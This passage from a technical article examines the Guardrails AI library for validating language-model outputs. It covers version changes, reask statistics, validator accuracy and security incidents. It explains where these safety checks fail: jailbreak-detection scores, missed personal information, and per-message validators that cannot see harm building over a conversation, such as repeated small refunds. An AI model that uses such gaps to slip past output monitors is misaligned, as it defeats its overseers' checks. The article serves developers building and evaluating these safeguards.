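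With 0.6, the company also began requiring a Guardrails token for all validators. The requirement covered every version from 0.4 onward, so it affected people who hadn't upgraded.

### 0.9: a second call replaces the first

Since 0.5, developers could call `Guard.use` on any guard and apply a validator to one part of the data with the `on` argument, such as `"$.name"` for the name field. Before 0.9.0, a second call added its validator to the first. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.9.0*, a second call with the same `on` value now overwrites the first.

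This is probably the library's most dangerous change. Under 0.9, the example from the Hub's launch would check only for toxic language, because the second `use` call removes the competitor check. The guide mentions no error or warning. To keep both checks, developers have to pass both validators in one call, or fetch the existing ones with `get_validators` and add to that list.

Developers now also load and save guards on a server explicitly. They fetch a guard by name with `Guard.load`, where `Guard(name="my-guard")` used to do this. They save a guard with `Guard.save`, whereas the library used to save it automatically.

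The company didn't keep its own documentation up to date. The first guard example in the README for 0.9.1 passes a validator class and its arguments to `use` separately, a form that 0.9.0 had dropped. The README also shows the old way of fetching a guard by name and describes the server as running on Flask, a web framework that Guardrails AI had replaced in 0.6.

### 2026: the end of Hub installation, and Harvey

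Version 0.10.1, of 11 May 2026, came from an attacker and not from the company, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The next minor version, 0.11.0, reversed much of the distribution system that 0.4 had introduced. Validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, the public index for Python software, and need no API key. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* shows the change for a validator that detects personal information:

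```diff
- guardrails hub install hub://guardrails/detect_pii
+ pip install guardrails-ai-detect-pii
```

The import path also changes, but the registered names don't, so RAIL files that use those names keep working. Guardrails AI has rewritten older guides to match. The current copy of *Migrating to 0.4.0* describes validators moving to PyPI packages in that release, but they moved to the Hub.

The company also ended hosted inference, a free preview that had run some validators' machine-learning models on its servers since version 0.5. Developers now run those models on their own machines or set up their own endpoint. This can be much slower, since some models take tens of seconds on an ordinary processor but milliseconds on a graphics processor, according to Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference*.

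No source confirms the day the old services stopped. The 0.11 guide sets the final cutoff for the private registry and hosted inference at 6 August 2026. A profile by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, gives 25 August for both and for Hub installation, based on company sources checked on 28 August. The later date looks like a postponement and is probably more accurate, but Guardrails AI's remote inference page still listed 6 August in late October.

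The catalogue remained available after the installer was gone. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* still listed 65 validators in late November 2026, and PyPI has a package for each, including the two-words check from the bank example.

On 9 September 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, announced that it had acquired Guardrails AI. Rajpal, her co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team joined Harvey's product and engineering organisation to start work immediately on Harvey's AI projects. Harvey said the library had more than 250,000 downloads a month, which is consistent with the roughly 54,000 a week that DepScope recorded in the spring. It did not commit to maintaining the library.

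The newest release that Guardrails AI documents is 0.11.0, from before the acquisition. The Apache licence allows anyone to continue the work, but DepScope lists only one maintainer account for the package on PyPI. A successor would need access to that account or a new package name.

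## How far can the library's guarantees be trusted?

When a guard's result has `validation_passed` set to true, a developer might conclude that the output has the right structure, that it passed the validators, or that it is correct or safe. In the run on the Chase agreement, the structure was right and no validator reported a failure, but some values, such as the cash advance fee, were wrong.

A parser can determine exactly whether text conforms to a schema. Some validators are just as exact, like the one that counts the words in a fee's name. But no simple procedure can determine whether a reply is toxic or whether a document supports a claim. Validators for these questions usually run a machine-learning model, sometimes another large language model, and that model makes mistakes too. The guard reports a pass the same way for both kinds of validator, so a developer can't tell from `validation_passed`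 how reliable the check was.

### What reasking does to the error rate

As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt by the model is good with probability 0.8, and the validator passes every good output and 10% of bad ones. An attempt then passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without reasks, the guard returns a good output for 80% of requests, a bad one for 2% and nothing for 18%.

If the guard allows two reasks and the attempts are independent, it returns nothing only when all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.18³, or about 0.6%. It makes a second call in 18% of cases and a third in 0.18², or about 3%, so it averages 1.21 calls. Each call has a 2% chance of producing a bad output that passes, so the guard returns a bad output in 0.02 × 1.21, or about 2.4%, of cases.

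| | No reasks | Two reasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard returns a good output | 80.0% | 97.0% |
| Guard returns a bad output | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Guard returns nothing | 18.0% | 0.6% |
| Average model calls | 1 | 1.21 |

Reasks raise the chance of getting an output from 82% to 99.4% with about a fifth more calls, but they don't make the outputs the program receives more trustworthy. About 2.4% of those outputs are bad with or without reasks, because reasks only replace rejected outputs, and the validator checks the replacements with the same accuracy.

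The assumption of independence is also too generous. A model that misreads an agreement gets the same agreement and much the same prompt on the next attempt, so whatever misled it is still there. In the extreme case, the model always gets 80% of requests right and always gets the other 20% wrong. If the validator judges each attempt independently, two reasks then produce no more good outputs, but they give the model three chances to pass a bad output on each request it gets wrong. The guard therefore returns a bad output for 0.2 × (1 − 0.9³), or 5.4%, of requests.

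The error message in a reask prompt should have the opposite effect, since it gives the model information it didn't have the first time. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, the rule and the message.

### Retrying in practice

No published study appears to test Guardrails' reask loop on its own. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested a similar loop built directly on Pydantic. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from two public datasets, one about finance. Each question went through three steps, each with its own Pydantic schema in the prompt. When an output failed validation, the program sent the error back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

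Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% conformed to the schema. With retries, 948 of 973 runs (97.4%) completed all three steps, so the loop repaired most failures. But 25 steps used up all four attempts, compared with about 10 expected if every attempt had failed independently at the first-attempt rate. Of those 25, 24 came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and in each of the 24 the same field was over its length limit on every attempt.

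The feedback was partly to blame. Haiku put its JSON inside a Markdown code block in every first answer, so the strict parser rejected the whole response. The resulting error covered only the JSON syntax, not the length limit. In 23 of the 24 steps, the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out.

Guardrails would probably avoid much of this, because it looks for JSON inside the response before parsing. Verma calculated that ignoring pure formatting failures would have raised the success rate of first attempts to 85.8%. But a missing field can hide other errors in Guardrails, because it keeps the validators from running in that round.

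Some of the rejected outputs may have been usable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text exceeded a length limit, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, only 10 failures remained. The next program may require the length limit, but if the limit is only a guess, each retry uses another model call to shorten a text that was fine. The study measured only conformance, so it can't show how many of the passing outputs were correct.

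The content of the error message can matter more than the number of retries. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small open models play 50 generated text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands. If the game rejected the plan, the program returned an error and asked again, with at most four calls in total. Only the feedback differed between conditions.

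| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 games won | 8 of 50 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus commands that would be valid | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from listing valid commands. Sending this information as JSON rather than ordinary sentences made almost no difference. In a smaller test on 15 of the games, neither model won more games with a limit of eight calls instead of four when it saw only the original error.

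These results give developers using Guardrails a good reason to look at a validator's error message before raising `num_reasks`. The messages that worked resembled the one in the enchanted forest game, which listed the four permitted weapons, rather than the length check's "shorter than None characters". However, many rules have no short list of valid answers. The error message from a two-words check, for example, can't specify which two words to use.

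Ray and Goyal also ran 15 programming tasks in which the validator had access to one test and the others were hidden. Qwen's programs all passed the visible test at the first attempt, so the loop never triggered a repair, but one of the 15 failed the hidden tests. Better feedback couldn't have helped, because the validator had found no error to report.

### Preventing structural errors

Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens during generation, should make retries for structure unnecessary, but the guarantee depends on how much of the schema the software supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real projects, and tested six constrained-decoding systems on most of them. The open-source systems ran with a very small model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, while OpenAI's and Google's ran with the companies' own models.

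Guidance, an open-source system with no connection to Guardrails, did best on most of the datasets. OpenAI's service followed a different strategy.

| Schemas | Llama alone: valid output | With Guidance: valid output | OpenAI: schemas accepted | OpenAI: valid when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
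| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI rejected most of the complicated schemas and was very reliable on the ones it accepted. The open-source systems accepted more, but they sometimes timed out or produced output that didn't conform. On the official test suite for JSON Schema, one of them, XGrammar, let through invalid data at least once in 38 of 45 categories. These figures are from January 2025, almost two years ago, and the models and systems may have improved since. But because a system can accept a schema without enforcing all of it, it still makes sense to validate the output afterward.

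Constrained decoding can also be faster than ordinary generation. On the function-call schemas, with a larger Llama model, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone, because Guidance can fill in some tokens without running the model. Outlines, another open-source system, took 30.3 milliseconds per token and needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. A reask always requires at least one more model call.

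Enforcing a format had little effect on correctness. Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% without constraints to 83.8% with Guidance, so the constraints at least didn't make the answers worse. About one answer in six was still wrong, despite being valid JSON. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) calls this remaining problem a "semantic gap" whose size depends on the size of the model.

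### How accurate are the validators?

The most direct figures for the library's validators come from Guardrails AI, the company that makes them. Its *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 products in six categories. The company chose the datasets and ran the tests, and it came first in every category.

The scores appear to be F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the validator's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a validator needs both to score well, and 1 is perfect. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* gives these as the best results:

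| Category | Best score |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 0.93 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.81 |
| Hallucinations | 0.77 |
| Harmful content | 0.72 |
| Mentions of competitors | 0.67 |
| Personal information | 0.65 |

The scores are modest, even if the company's choice of tests favoured its own products. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.65 would mean the validator misses 35% of the personal information and 35% of its warnings are false alarms. For jailbreaks, Guardrails AI uses a "Max F1" score, which normally means the score at the threshold that works best on the test data. A developer who must choose a threshold in advance may do worse. The company also found that Anthropic's model caught more of the attacks than the Guardrails AI validator did, but with many more false positives.

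Presidio, a widely used detector of personal information, had a recall of only 0.39 in Guardrails AI's tests. A validator with that recall would miss 61% of bad outputs, compared with 10% in the earlier illustration. With the other numbers unchanged, the guard would return a bad output for 12.2% of requests without reasks and 13.2% with two reasks. The illustration also assumed that the validator never rejects a good output, which no detector in the index achieves.

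Better checks can take longer. The company's detector of personal information takes 0.65 seconds on a CPU and 0.07 on a GPU. For hallucinations, Guardrails AI lists a latency of 4.27 for its best validator, ProvenanceLLM, and 0.69 for the runner-up, Minicheck. The page labels these figures as milliseconds, but they are almost certainly seconds, the unit on the company's other pages. ProvenanceLLM takes about six times as long as Minicheck and scores 0.77 instead of 0.75. A guard that reasks must also check each new output, which adds the validator's running time again on every round.

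### Combining checks, and what they can't see

No single validator is reliable enough, so part of the case for a library like Guardrails is that it can combine several. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this as the practical engineering view, in which safety comes from many control points that people can inspect. A developer can replace a weak validator without retraining the model, and can see in the logs which check failed.

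Combining validators can catch more bad outputs, but it can also reject more good ones. If two validators each pass 10% of bad outputs and make their mistakes independently, only 1% get past both. If each also rejects 5% of good outputs, the two together reject almost 10%. Validators that rely on similar models probably miss some of the same bad outputs, which makes the real benefit smaller. Ramnauth and colleagues also warn that many layers of checks can slow a system down and annoy its users.

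Their main criticism is that Guardrails and similar frameworks check single inputs and outputs, while some harm develops over a long exchange. They give the example of a mental-health assistant told to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. If the signs accumulate over several turns, the assistant may never apply the instruction, even though each reply looks acceptable. The same problem arises when a model takes actions. A validator that limits refunds to $100 would pass ten refunds of $90 to the same customer.

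A developer could partly work around this by including the conversation so far or the total already refunded in a validator's metadata. But the application has to keep track of this history, and someone has to write a rule for when a series of acceptable steps becomes unacceptable.

Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that monitors the whole interaction, so it has more context than a Guardrails validator. It can block a response, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where a separate safety system can override the main controller, and used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They acknowledge that it offers no absolute guarantee, since the second model can misinterpret the situation and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

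### Security of the library itself

Guardrails often runs inside the application it protects, so it may have access to the application's files and API keys. Three security problems show that developers also had to trust the specifications they loaded, the validators they installed and the library package.

The flaw in RAIL files affected versions from 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a malicious file could contain Python code that the library would execute while validating the XML. The victim only had to load the file. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, and a later entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), rates it at 8.8 because it treats the flaw as open to attack over a network. The danger was easy to overlook because RAIL files look like descriptions of data and people had good reason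 to share them. OSV's *GHSA-f8hx-f4xw-c646* (2024) describes a lesser flaw, in which XML's ability to refer to outside files could expose private data.

Installing validators from the Hub carried a similar risk. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) covers every version through 0.6.7 and has a severity of 9.8. The installer ran a script named in each validator's Hub-supplied manifest without proper checks. Anyone able to publish a malicious validator could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it. The entry lists no actual attacks.

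The third problem was an actual attack, in which someone published version 0.10.1 of the library on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) identifies this version as part of a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals credentials, uses them to spread to other packages and tries to remain on the infected machine. Security researchers found the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

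The maintainers told users to go back to 0.10.0. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) records that they advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential accessible from it and check GitHub for unauthorised changes. They also planned to cancel all Guardrails Hub API keys on the afternoon of 13 May. NVD reports that a clean version, 0.10.2, followed.

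The maintainers found no requests from the malicious version to their servers, and no evidence that user data had left through their systems. This is limited reassurance, because a worm that steals credentials from users' machines can send them elsewhere. The domains that OSV associates with the attack don't appear to belong to Guardrails AI.

Since validators moved to PyPI in version 0.11.0, developers no longer have to trust the Hub's manifests, but each validator is now a separate package that an attacker could compromise, as happened with version 0.10.1 of Guardrails. Pinning exact versions, as the maintainers recommended after that attack, keeps a new malicious release from being installed automatically.
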